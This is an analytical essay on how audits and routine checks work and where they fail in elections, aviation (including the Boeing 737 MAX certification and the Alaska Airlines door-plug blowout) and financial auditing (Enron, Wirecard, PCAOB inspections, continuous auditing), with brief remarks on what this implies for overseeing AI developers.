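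Georgia has tried to fill this gap with software that reads images of every ballot. After the primary of May 2026, it covered all 1,785 contests and found 159 discrepancies in 2,081,900 ballot cards, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Ballot Image Audit Proves Georgia Elections are Most Accurate in Nation* (2026). This is a useful check on the counting software, but it is weaker than a hand count because a fault that altered the images would cause errors in both the original count and the audit.

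Critics of the Texas audit also wanted officials to investigate whether the voters were eligible. They are right that checking the count cannot reveal this, but the full hand count they asked for cannot reveal it either, because a ballot cast by an ineligible voter looks like any other. Checking eligibility requires an audit of the voter rolls. Georgia published one in September 2026, in which state auditors estimated that at most 0.1% of registration records would have let someone vote despite an unverified identity, an invalid address or unverified eligibility (Georgia Secretary of State's *State Audit Proves Georgia is National Leader in Clean Voter Lists* (2026)). Because the ballot is secret, an auditor who finds an ineligible voter usually cannot find that person's ballot, so officials have to check the rolls before the election to prevent ineligible votes from being counted.

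Election officials usually audit their own count as part of certifying it. Wisconsin Election Integrity's *An Illustrated Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* contrasts this with the use of independent auditors in other fields. New Mexico, which brings in an independent auditor, and Connecticut, which works with its state university, are exceptions. Elsewhere, audits rely heavily on openness in place of independence. Officials publish the tallies before the dice are rolled to choose the sample, members of the public can check the draw, and workers from both parties may read the ballots together, so an official would have to cheat in front of people with reason to object.

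### Why elections are easier to audit than most systems

When the polls close, the set of ballots is complete and the manifest lists them all, so officials can give every ballot a known chance of selection. Auditors have no such list of the situations a chemical plant will face next year, or of everything users will ask an AI model. Ballots in a guarded room also stay as they were, whereas a plant's smoke can change within weeks, so the engineers who repeated pollution readings in Gujarat had to hurry.

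The paper is also a separate record. When voters mark ballots by hand, they create this record before any scanner reads it, so a scanner fault cannot alter it. In a company, by contrast, the same managers may control both the accounts and many of the documents an auditor would use to check them.

The audit tests whether the reported winner actually won, which is either true or false. The margin of victory determines how much error is tolerable, so nobody has to argue about it. By contrast, someone auditing a boiler's safety must first decide how safe is safe enough, and the owner and the neighbours may well disagree.

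Together these conditions give election officials a last resort that few other auditors have. If the sample leaves them in doubt, they can settle the question by reading every ballot, at a cost they can estimate in advance. Aircraft engineers, for example, have no equivalent, because they cannot test every flight an aircraft will make.

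## What decades of routine checks in aviation show

Aviation relies on several layers of checks. Mechanics check the aircraft, software checks how the pilots flew it, observers watch crews at work, and auditors examine airlines and the governments that regulate them.

### Four layers of checks

Scheduled maintenance is the oldest kind of routine check in aviation. Mechanics inspect, repair or replace parts after a set number of flying hours, flights or months, whether or not anyone has reported a problem.

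The second layer grew out of accident investigation. In the 1960s regulators began to require flight recorders on large airliners. The first engraved five measurements on metal foil: heading, altitude, airspeed, vertical acceleration and time. Modern recorders can store more than 3,000, and airlines now analyse data from ordinary flights as well. Airbus' *Flight Data Analysis (FDA), a Predictive Tool for Safety Management System (SMS)* describes the procedure. When the aircraft reaches the gate, staff collect the data or the aircraft sends it over a wireless link. Software compares the measurements with preset limits, such as how high the aircraft should be at each stage of its approach. If the aircraft was too high at 1,200, 800 and 400 feet, the software combines the three into one event, an approach that was too high all the way down.

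Analysts then remove corrupted data and training flights, which would distort the statistics. They investigate severe events one by one and look for trends in the rest. If the airline changes a procedure in response, later flights show whether the change worked. Airbus recommends monitoring at least 90% of flights, rather than a small sample. However, the software flags only predefined deviations, so a crew that misunderstands its aircraft but stays within the limits will not trigger an event.

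The third layer, the Line Operations Safety Audit, can reveal some of what the recorder misses. A trained observer sits in the cockpit on an ordinary flight and notes the difficulties the crew meets, the mistakes it makes and how it deals with them. The airline then looks for patterns across many flights. *Advancing Aviation Safety Through In-Time Safety Management* (Samu and Kiernan, 2025) cites an estimate that pilots have to manage a malfunction or an unexpected condition on about 20% of flights. Almost all of these flights land safely, so accident investigators never examine them. A weakness of the audit is that crews know someone is watching and may fly more carefully than usual.

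Airlines generally promise not to punish pilots for what these two layers reveal, whereas inspections in Indonesia deterred theft through the threat of punishment. Pilots share the danger, so the airline mainly needs honest information from them. A promise of immunity might only encourage a company that saves money by skimping on repairs.

The fourth layer is audits of whole organisations. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, runs the IATA Operational Safety Audit. Auditors compare an airline's manuals and practice with a common standard, and the airline must correct any faults they find before it can join a public registry. It must then renew its registration, traditionally every two years. IATA requires its members to pass, so it sets the test for the airlines that fund it.

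The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits governments to check whether they have adequate aviation laws, enough qualified inspectors and a working system for licensing airlines and resolving safety problems. When these audits became compulsory in 1999, ICAO visited states periodically, so its information about a country could be years out of date. In 2013 it fully launched a "continuous monitoring approach", in which states keep their own information up to date online. ICAO combines this with other data to decide whether each state needs a full audit, a shorter visit or only a review of documents. The monitoring is less continuous than its name suggests, since much of the information comes from the government under review and visits may still be years apart. But ICAO can now visit a state because its inspectorate is deteriorating, without waiting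 for that state's turn.

### Overhauls that did not help

Until the late 1950s, airlines and regulators assumed that every part had a right age for overhaul and that more frequent overhauls made aircraft safer. Nowlan and Heap (1978), in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, describe how operating records contradicted this. United Airlines, where both worked, had studied over several years how a part's chance of failing changed with age, and found six patterns.

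| Chance of failure as the part ages | Share of parts |
|---|---|
| High at first, then steady, then rising sharply | 4% |
| Steady or slowly rising, then rising sharply | 2% |
| Slowly rising, with no clear wear-out age | 5% |
| Low when new, quickly rising to a steady level | 7% |
| Constant | 14% |
| High at first, then constant or rising very slowly | 68% |

Only the parts in the first two rows, 6% of the total, began to wear out at a clear age. For the 89% in the last three rows, an age limit could not improve reliability. In the largest group, a part was most likely to fail when it was new or newly overhauled, so replacing a sound old part with an overhauled one made failure more likely for a while. Nowlan and Heap concluded that scheduled overhauls often increased the overall failure rate of complex equipment.

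However, the figures in the table are counts of part types and don't show how dangerous each part's failure would be. The parts that did wear out included tyres, brake pads, compressor blades and the aircraft's structure. Age limits are still essential for some parts whose failure from metal fatigue could cause a crash. Manufacturers test these parts until they fail and may then set the limit at a third or a quarter of the average life.

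Even for a part that becomes less reliable with age, a compulsory overhaul may not be worth the cost. Nowlan and Heap calculated the effect of an age limit on an engine used on the Boeing 737. With no limit, there would be about 552 failures in a million operating hours. Overhauling every engine that reached 2,000 hours would reduce this to 416, but mechanics would also have to remove 302 engines that had not failed. In workshop costs alone, the limit would save money only if a scheduled overhaul cost less than about 45% as much as repairing a failed engine.

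Expert inspectors could not reliably tell which engines needed an overhaul. In 1959 a team took apart two types of piston engine that had reached their age limits. One type failed often, but the team found the surviving engines in very good condition and recommended a longer limit. The other rarely failed, but the team thought many of its parts were too worn to last and advised against an extension. Statistical analysis suggested that neither engine's failure rate would change abruptly beyond its limit. United extended both limits, and this prediction proved correct. The airline eventually ran the second engine to 3,300 hours between overhauls, although inspectors objected at every step.

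From 1962 United also tested a less intrusive overhaul on some components. Mechanics repaired the immediate fault, dealt with known points of wear and confirmed that the component worked, without taking it completely apart. The only notable difference from fully overhauled components was that fewer of these failed soon after returning to service. This is the most direct evidence in the book that thorough maintenance can do harm.

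Airlines put these findings into practice on new aircraft. The first maintenance programme for the Douglas DC-8, in 1959, required scheduled overhauls of 339 items. The programme for the later DC-10 required seven. United spent more than four million working hours on structural inspections of the DC-8 before it could extend the interval between major inspections to 20,000 flying hours. For the larger Boeing 747, it needed 66,000 working hours to reach the same interval. Nowlan and Heap report no loss of reliability.

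Their evidence is limited because the airline did not assign the new policies at random and had a financial interest in doing less maintenance. Engineers were also improving the parts while the intervals grew longer, and Nowlan and Heap acknowledge that these improvements more than offset any slight increase in failures at higher ages. So the records show that airlines could safely abandon most overhauls while parts were getting better, but they are weaker evidence that the overhauls had never helped.

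### Inspecting the condition of a part

Airlines replaced most overhauls with what Nowlan and Heap call "on-condition" tasks. Mechanics look for a specific sign that a part is starting to fail and leave the part in service if they don't find one. This works only if the sign is detectable, mechanics know how much deterioration is too much, and the time between the sign and the failure is reasonably consistent. If a crack takes at least 1,000 hours to grow from a visible size to a dangerous one, inspections every 400 hours give mechanics at least two chances to see it.

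One check on the 747's engines needed almost no equipment. Bolts that held a seal in place inside the turbine sometimes broke, and the pieces rattled when the fan turned. A mechanic rotated the fan very slowly, listened at the back of the engine and estimated the number of broken bolts from the rattles. The engine could stay in service with up to three broken bolts, but if there were more, someone had to look inside with a viewing instrument within 75 hours. For another part of the same engine, the interval between inspections shrank from 600 hours to 200, 75 and finally 30 as heat damage spread.

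Nowlan and Heap wanted to keep checks for hidden faults. If the crew would not notice that a device had failed, their method requires either a scheduled task or a design change that makes the failure visible. Some fire-warning systems, for example, are important enough that crews test them before every flight.

The risk of doing harm also affects how often to check. Suppose each test of the boiler's safety valve has a 1% chance of leaving it stuck until the next test. The tests will then put the valve out of action about 1% of the time, however often the engineer does them, in addition to any faults that arise by themselves. Monthly tests are still much better than yearly ones, but even daily tests could not get the total below 1%. For a part whose failure has an immediate effect, such as an engine, the harm grows with every check. If a mechanic takes an engine apart to check it twice as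 often, bad reassembly will cause twice as many failures.

### What accident rates can show

Flying has become much safer during the decades in which these checks spread. Samu and Kiernan give a fatal accident rate of five or six per million flights in the 1970s and about 0.5 in recent years. But they credit significant gains to the older approach of investigating accidents and correcting the causes. Millam (2017), in *Evolution of Safety and Learning in the Aviation Industry*, observes that improvement has levelled off in some regions and for some types of aircraft. That levelling off is a good reason to study ordinary flights, since rare accidents provide few lessons, but it doesn't show how many accidents such study has prevented.

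The US Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint group of government and industry, reported an 83% fall in the risk of death on commercial flights between 1998 and 2008. Much of its early work was analysing past accidents and persuading airlines to adopt the most promising remedies, so reactive oversight deserves much of any credit. In the same years, equipment that warns pilots when they are flying towards high ground became standard, airlines replaced old aircraft and changed their training, and more of them began to analyse flight data. There was no comparison group without these changes, so we cannot tell how much each contributed to the fall.

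A percentage based on so few crashes also depends heavily on the dates chosen. In February 2009, shortly after the period ended, an airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people.

IATA reports that in 2024 airlines that had passed its audit had 0.92 accidents per million flights, while other airlines had 1.70. This gap could exist even if the audit had never improved an airline. Suppose airlines from well-regulated countries have 0.8 accidents per million flights, airlines from elsewhere have 2.4, and audits change neither rate. If airlines from well-regulated countries operate 90% of the flights by airlines that passed the audit but only 45% of the flights by other airlines, the two rates will be 0.96 and 1.68, close to those IATA reports.

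The audit also selects for more careful airlines, because a careless one is less likely to apply or to pass. A passenger may reasonably prefer a registered airline for this reason, but a regulator deciding whether to make the audit compulsory needs to know whether airlines become safer after they join. Comparing each airline's record before and after its first audit with the records of similar airlines that joined later would give much better evidence of this. Chance would still be a problem, because there were only a few dozen accidents worldwide in 2024.

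### Who approved the 737 MAX

An aircraft's design and each finished aircraft need official approval before the aircraft can carry passengers. The FAA delegates part of this work to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the agency's behalf while the company pays them. At Boeing, the delegated tasks have included inspecting aircraft and issuing the certificates that allow them to fly.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a false reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, reviewed the aircraft's approval. It concluded in 2021 that weaknesses in certification and delegation had hindered the FAA's oversight, and that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software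 until after the first crash.

The case strongly supports independent review, but independence alone would not have been enough. An outside engineer with the same incomplete understanding of the software might have approved it too. The FAA needed to find out what the software could do without relying on Boeing to point out what mattered, and a regulator of AI developers would face the same difficulty.

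Routine checks in service were unlikely to expose the fault either. The software was dangerous when the sensor failed, so data from thousands of flights with a working sensor would have looked normal. The one warning came on the evening before the first crash, when a different crew flying the same aircraft had the same problem and landed safely. The flight recorder held the evidence, but the aircraft took off again the next morning, before anyone had understood it.

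### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at about 14,830 feet. The plug was a panel that filled an opening for an emergency exit the airline did not need. The aircraft landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the four bolts meant to stop the plug from moving upwards were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft about two months earlier. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the plug had shifted upwards by fractions of an inch on earlier flights until it came free.

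Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug on 18 September 2023 to repair some rivets beside it. The next day, when none of the specialists in such work were on duty, someone closed it without the bolts, so the repair introduced a worse fault than the one it was meant to fix, as a bad overhaul can.

Boeing required anyone who removed an approved part to create a removal record, which would have led to an inspection after the part was reinstalled. Nobody created one for the plug, so it was never inspected. This check relied on the same workers whose mistakes it was supposed to catch.

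FAA inspectors completed 76 audits at the factory in the year to September 2023 and recorded 68 alleged violations. None of the 68 specifically mentioned the instruction for removing parts, even though the FAA and Boeing both knew that workers had trouble following it. The instruction was more than 50 pages long, and Boeing had substantially revised it 11 times in ten years. Between 2018 and 2023, Boeing disclosed nine compliance cases involving the instruction, and the FAA raised another seven. The NTSB concluded that the FAA's systems for planning audits and keeping records could not identify such a recurring problem. The FAA normally destroyed records of violations five years after closing a case, which made a ten-year pattern even harder to see.

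Boeing also had a voluntary safety management system, a company-wide procedure for finding and reducing risks before they cause accidents. The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) calls the system inadequate and says it lacked formal FAA oversight. None of the 15 production staff and managers whom investigators asked could explain what a safety management system was.

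After the accident, the FAA audited the production line again and found problems with the control of manufacturing, the handling and storage of parts, and the control of finished products. The New York Times reported in March 2024 that Boeing had failed 33 of the 89 product checks, or 37%. That rate may not be typical of earlier years, because inspectors probably look harder after an accident and focus more on places where they already suspect problems.

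### Whether more audits would have helped

The DOT Office of Inspector General began a separate audit of the FAA's oversight of Boeing's factories well before the blowout. Its report, *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), found that the FAA had carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, when its own rules required only 54.

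However, the standard was very low. Final assembly of the 737 and the 787 involves more than 6,800 processes. Even if each of the 300 audits had checked a different process, they would have covered fewer than 5% of them. The FAA had only five inspectors assigned to the 737 line when the aircraft with the missing bolts was in the factory.

More audits of the same kind would still have missed a lot. Inspectors largely decided what to examine, and a senior official said they tended to choose processes they already knew. They usually came during the first shift from Monday to Friday, although some work took place only at other times. The FAA kept a list only of the processes where inspectors had found violations, so it couldn't calculate a failure rate or see which areas nobody had checked. Boeing had data showing which areas and shifts at its 787 plant produced the most faulty work, but the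 inspectors didn't ask for it when they assessed the plant's risks.

Checking finished aircraft at random would probably not have found the missing bolts either. After the accident, operators inspected the other aircraft of the same model, 169 of them by mid-February, and found the bolts installed on every one. An inspector who examined the door plugs on ten of the 170 would have had about a 6% chance of picking the faulty aircraft. A better check would have been to sample recent repairs and see whether each one that involved removing a part had a removal record. That would have tested the procedure that failed in this case and had failed many times before.

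Inspectors also treated repeated faults as isolated ones. In three years they recorded 107 violations concerning inspection and testing at the 737 plant and classed only three as systemic. One violation they classed as isolated was in work instructions that Boeing used on every aircraft. The FAA did not require Boeing to look for the underlying cause of an isolated violation.

A manufacturer is supposed to inspect the first example of a new part against every requirement of the design, and to repeat the inspection until the part passes. For the Boeing 787's seven main fuselage sections, the inspector general's office found a completed inspection for only one, which was also the only one without reported manufacturing errors. One supplier did its first such inspection on the 534th section it made. Neither Boeing nor the FAA had realised how many inspections were missing or had failed. Seven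 sections are too few to prove that the inspections prevent errors, but faulty parts on the 787 led to losses of more than $5.8 billion, and reviewing the inspection records would have cost far less.

Lack of independence explains less of the door-plug accident than of the MAX crashes. The FAA had taken back the power to issue certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in November 2019, so Boeing's employees did not give this one its final approval. But the cabin wall would have hidden the plug by then, so an independent inspector at that stage could not make up for the missing inspection earlier in production.

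Independence still mattered when the FAA followed up problems. Boeing itself disclosed about 63% of the nearly 1,100 violations on record from 2021 to 2023, and such disclosures can spare a company a penalty. They provide information that five inspectors could never gather alone. But the FAA also relied on Boeing to diagnose the causes. At least three times, it accepted "institutionalized inertia" as the explanation for repeated violations at one supplier, then approved changes to inspections that did nothing about the supplier's culture. FAA managers also began a request to give Boeing's delegated staff more powers without knowing that the FAA was investigating complaints of pressure on those staff.

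In both Boeing cases, reports written afterwards make the decisive warning look more obvious than it was at the time, when it was one of hundreds. They also leave out whatever the FAA's audits prevented. But the parts-removal problem was in both organisations' records for years, and finding it again would have achieved little unless someone had been required to fix it. After the NTSB announced its findings, the FAA told CBS News that it had "fundamentally changed" how it oversees Boeing. The FAA's target dates for acting on the inspector general's recommendations run until March 2028.

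## What financial audit catches and misses

A listed company must have an outside accounting firm check its accounts every year. The company pays for the check and, in the United States, a committee of its own board chooses the firm.

### How a yearly audit works

The company's managers write the accounts, and the auditor looks for material errors, those large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Many auditors start with a threshold of about 5% of yearly profit before tax, or $5 million for a company that earns $100 million. A smaller error can still be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit. But an employee's theft of $100,000 from this company would fall far below the threshold, and the auditor does not look for thefts that small. This is one reason external auditors found so few of the cases in the fraud examiners' survey.

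Auditors can't check every transaction, so they take samples. In one common method they sample dollars instead of invoices, which makes a $1 million invoice 1,000 times as likely to come up as a $1,000 one. Suppose the accounts show customers owe the company $100 million, and the auditor wants 95% confidence that no more than $5 million of this is false. By the rule of three, the auditor must draw 60 dollars (3 divided by 5%) and check the invoice each one belongs to. In practice the limit for any single item in the accounts would be lower than $5 million, because errors in several items can add up.

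This method works for money that a company claims to have. It can't find a debt that the company has left out, because the auditor can only sample items on the list. Election officials have the same problem with ballots missing from the manifest.

Auditors also test the company's internal controls, such as a rule that a second person must approve each payment. If the controls work, auditors can examine fewer payments directly. For larger American public companies, auditors must give a separate opinion on the controls. Controls are better at stopping junior staff than executives, who can often override them.

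Where possible, auditors get evidence from outside the company, for example by writing directly to its customers and banks. For some figures, such as the value of a twenty-year gas contract, auditors may have little evidence besides the managers' estimate.

If the auditor is satisfied, it issues an unqualified opinion, which states that the accounts are fair in all material respects. Otherwise, it can list exceptions, reject the accounts or decline to give an opinion. It can also warn that the company may not survive another year. The opinion offers "reasonable assurance", which the professional standards define as a high but not absolute level of assurance, without attaching a number. Election officials can state a 5% risk limit because they draw ballots at random and can read each one, whereas a financial auditor has to combine samples with judgements about estimates, controls and the managers'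 honesty.

### What people think an audit promises

Many people take an unqualified audit opinion to mean that a company is honest and financially healthy. Accountants use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public expects of auditors and what auditors promise or deliver.

*An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap* (Porter, 1993) surveyed auditors and the people who rely on them in New Zealand, and divided the gap by cause. About half came from duties that auditors could reasonably take on but that no law or standard required. Unreasonable expectations made up 34%, and auditors' failure to perform existing duties made up 16%. The survey is more than thirty years old, and the split depends on Porter's test of which duties were worth their cost. If the split is roughly right, explaining audits better to the public would close only about a third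 of the gap.

Auditors' most disputed duty is finding fraud. American standards require them to seek reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud, so looking for large frauds is part of their job. Auditors rightly say that forged documents and collusion can defeat a properly conducted audit, but that does not excuse every audit that missed a fraud.

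### Enron and Wirecard

Enron, a Texan energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts every year. Enron had kept debts and losses out of those accounts by moving them to partnerships, some run by its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. The rules allowed this if, among other conditions, outsiders supplied at least 3% of a partnership's capital. In one partnership, Chewco, Enron had secretly provided cash to back more than half of the outsiders' share. Andersen checked the partnership's documents but said Enron had not told it about this side agreement.

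Andersen knew much more about some of the other partnerships. According to the 2002 Powers report, which Enron's board commissioned, Andersen charged $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and Fastow's partnerships alone. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to how Enron accounted for some of these deals. Enron complained about him, and Andersen responded by taking him off Enron matters in March 2001.

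Outsiders working from published accounts were among the first to raise doubts in public. The investor James Chanos bet against Enron's shares, and in March 2001 Bethany McLean asked in *Fortune* how the company made its money. In August Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice-president, warned the chairman that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* wrote about Fastow's partnerships in October, and in November Enron reduced its reported profits since 1997 by almost $600 million.

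Wirecard, a German payments company, reported €1.9 billion in cash that trustees supposedly held for it in Asian banks. The money probably never existed, but Wirecard's auditor, EY, approved its financial statements for years. In June 2020 the *Financial Times* reported that between 2016 and 2018 EY had not asked the Singapore bank directly about Wirecard's supposed accounts there, and had relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and Wirecard itself.

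The *Financial Times* journalist Dan McCrum began questioning Wirecard's accounts in 2015, and from 2019 he published allegations based on documents from a whistleblower in the company's Singapore office. In response, Germany's financial regulator temporarily banned bets against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against journalists. Wirecard then hired KPMG to clear its name, but KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not verify much of the business. In June, two Philippine banks told Wirecard's auditor, EY, that documents appearing to show €1.9 billion of the company's cash were false. EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts, and Wirecard filed for insolvency within days.

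Asking a bank to confirm a balance is one of the most ordinary steps in an audit, and it exposed the Wirecard fraud as soon as the right banks answered. EY nevertheless called the fraud elaborate and said even a very thorough audit might miss one like it. In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on certain new clients, including listed companies.

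Larger samples would not have helped in either case, because Enron's debts were not on the list being sampled and Wirecard's evidence was forged. The auditors needed to ask people the company did not control, and Enron's auditors at Andersen also needed to act on what they already knew. Both cases are famous because the audits failed, so they cannot be used to estimate how often audits fail.

### Checking the auditors

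Before Enron's collapse, large American audit firms reviewed each other. Deloitte gave Andersen's quality controls a clean report, released shortly after Enron's bankruptcy. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms instead.

The Board inspects audit firms every year if they have more than 100 public companies as clients, and at least once every three years if they have fewer. Its inspectors choose most of the audits they examine by risk, and some at random. They mainly read the auditor's files and question its staff. This is a weaker check than the one in the Gujarat experiment, where engineers measured the smoke again, because an inspector who reads a file may not notice that a bank document in it is forged.

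The Board did not begin inspecting firms at random, but researchers have found some good substitutes for an experiment. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. The Board could inspect auditors in some countries, but others, such as China, refused access. Auditors the Board could inspect more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups of auditors had not differed in these ways before inspections began, so the possibility of inspection probably caused the difference. But other differences between the two groups of countries may also have changed over the period.

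DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, followed the same audit firms over time. When inspectors found more faults in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm went on to reject the controls of more clients. It issued more rejections to clients whose accounts turned out to be wrong, which suggests that its audits had improved and that it hadn't just become more cautious. Its fees also rose, so clients paid for at least part of the extra work.

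Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, compared companies that came under the inspection regime at different times, depending on their auditor and the end of their financial year. Investors reacted more strongly to news of a company's profits once the regime covered it, which implies that they trusted the figures more. That trust can be misplaced, as it was with Wirecard, so the study is better evidence of investors' confidence than of the figures' accuracy. Still, the three studies together are fairly strong evidence that inspecting auditors improves audits. None of them measures how many large frauds the inspections prevented.

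### A sudden improvement

The Board's main published measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion. An audit can fail this test even if the accounts are correct. For the four largest firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), the combined rate rose and then fell steeply.

| Year of inspection | Big Four audits with too little evidence |
|---|---|
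| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

The figures come from two Thomson Reuters articles, *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* and, for 2025, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. In 2025, deficiency rates ranged from 5% at Deloitte and EY to 13% at KPMG. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were at 34% and 33%. The average for all inspected firms fell from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports further improvement across a broad range of firms in 2025. These rates are a poor estimate for audits in general because inspectors mostly pick risky ones.

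CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds that random variation explains the Big Four's improvement in inspection results in 2025 at one in 14,000. The remaining explanations are better audits, a change in how inspectors work, or a more lenient regulator, any of which could produce the same lower deficiency rate.

There is some reason to suspect leniency. The Board's chair, Erica Williams, was forced out in July 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026), the Board brought 37 disciplinary actions that year, down from 51, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million. It had finished most of those cases before Williams left. Ellis (2026) writes that the Board's budget has also been cut, under pressure from the Trump administration to deregulate. Regulators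 elsewhere who inspect the same global networks reported a rise in problems in their 2025 survey, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

On the other hand, the Big Four's rate was already falling in 2024, under the old leadership. Inspectors also still fault a third of BDO's audits, so they have not stopped looking for problems. In 2025 they found fault with 66% of the audits of brokerage firms they inspected, down from more than 75% (Bloomberg Government, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026). The Board could settle much of the question by having experienced inspectors re-inspect a random mix of audit files from both years, without telling them what the first inspectors concluded.

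The PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, set out plans in June 2026 to overhaul its inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). A new standard for audit firms' quality controls was due to take effect on 15 December 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares questions and answers resource on QC 1000*), but the PCAOB has been considering whether it imposes unnecessary costs (PCAOB, 2026).

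The expectations gap also exists for inspections of audit firms. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), a statement from the audit industry's own body, warns readers that inspection findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm. This warning is fair, and it applies in years when the findings are good as well as when they are bad.

### Continuous auditing

A yearly audit may examine a transaction many months after it happened. In the late 1980s, researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories built software to test the company's huge billing systems every day. Bell Laboratories' record of *Continuous Process Audit System* (1989) describes it as a response to the difficulty of auditing large databases.

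The software took figures from reports the billing system already produced, so it did not slow the system down. It checked whether the figures agreed with each other. Suppose $10 million of charges enter the system in a day, $200,000 of them fail an error check, and the amount held back for later billing rises by $300,000. Customers should receive bills for $9.5 million. If the bills come to $9.1 million, $400,000 is missing, and the software raises an alarm if that exceeds the normal variation.

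*The CPAS/CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) recommends four levels of alarm. Minor alarms concern faults in the auditing software itself, and low-level operational alarms go to the managers who run the system. More serious alarms call in an auditor, and the highest level warns top management of a crisis. Tests that auditors would normally do once a year could run daily. AT&T's internal auditors began to rely on the alarms but asked to keep the original reports as well.

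Later projects applied the idea to internal controls. Siemens had more than 150 installations of its main business software, and its auditors reviewed the controls every 18 to 24 months. A trial system compared the actual settings with the approved ones every night. Chan and colleagues report that about 62% of the controls could arguably be turned into automatic tests. Many of the rest needed a person to check them, such as whether a given system had documentation. At a large South American bank, internal auditors tracked 18 indicators across more than 1,400 branches and emailed regional managers about some of the unusual results.

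In *Design and Evaluation of a Continuous Data-Level Auditing System*, Kogan, Alles and colleagues (2014) tested how well such software detects errors by planting some in purchasing records from a large American health-care provider. The system first applied fixed rules to each transaction. It then used statistical models to predict daily totals from related ones, since goods usually arrive some days after an order and payment follows later. The researchers fitted the models to one part of the records and changed some figures in the rest by 10% to 400% of their true value.

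The models caught large errors much more reliably than small ones, and no type of model was always best. Detection improved when the simulated auditor corrected each error as soon as the software flagged it, because an uncorrected error distorts later predictions. This is good evidence for investigating alarms daily, but weaker evidence about fraud, because the planted errors were random. A thief who invents a matching order, delivery and payment would leave the relationships between the totals intact.

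### Why few companies adopted it

In 2018, Chan and colleagues described adoption of continuous auditing as "nominal" and noted that nobody had yet studied empirically whether it improves financial reporting. In 2025, about 36 years after the AT&T paper, the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring* still presented it as an opportunity for organisations to develop.

One obstacle to rule-based auditing is the work needed to set it up. At AT&T, the developers had to interview auditors and study their working papers to turn their knowledge into rules, and they needed many more experts than they had planned for. Somebody also has to update the rules whenever the system changes.

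False alarms are probably a bigger problem. Suppose a company has 50,000 transactions a day, five of them faulty, and the software catches four of those but also flags 1% of the sound ones. The auditors will receive about 504 alarms a day, four of them real. Alles, Brennan and colleagues (2006), in *Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls*, call preventing such "alarm floods" a critical task. To do this at Siemens, they ranked alarms and sent each to the person responsible. Siemens's auditors had worried that their colleagues would ignore the alarms or switch them off, according to ISACA's *Reducing Barriers to Adoption of CCM Through Alarm Management*. Raising the threshold for an alarm reduces the number of alarms but lets more real faults through.

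Continuous auditing can also weaken auditors' independence. AT&T's managers found the auditors' software useful, so the company built a second system on the same technology for managers and auditors to share. IBM's internal auditors commissioned monitoring systems and gradually persuaded managers to use them. Once managers depend on such a tool to catch mistakes, it is part of the company's controls, and auditors who test those controls are checking their own work. The simplest solution is to let managers own the tool and have someone else plant errors to test it.

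Better software would not have solved the problem at Wirecard. Even with daily checks, a program that read only the company's records would have found the missing €1.9 billion listed there.

### Whether audit is a ritual

Michael Power, an accounting professor, made a more general criticism in *The Audit Society* (1997). In the 1980s and 1990s, British governments extended audit from company accounts to institutions such as hospitals, schools and universities. Power argued that auditors can rarely observe directly whether a hospital treats patients well, so they examine the hospital's systems for checking itself, which he called "control of control". Organisations then produce the records that auditors want to see. Either these records have little to do with the real work, or the work changes to suit them. The public is reassured by a clean report but learns very little from it. When an audit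 fails, people usually ask for more audits instead of questioning the method.

In the Indonesian villages Olken studied, auditors mostly found that receipts were missing. FAA inspectors at Boeing tended to inspect processes they already knew. After Enron, Congress responded to a failed audit by adding another layer of checking, and the new inspectors spend much of their time reading auditors' files.

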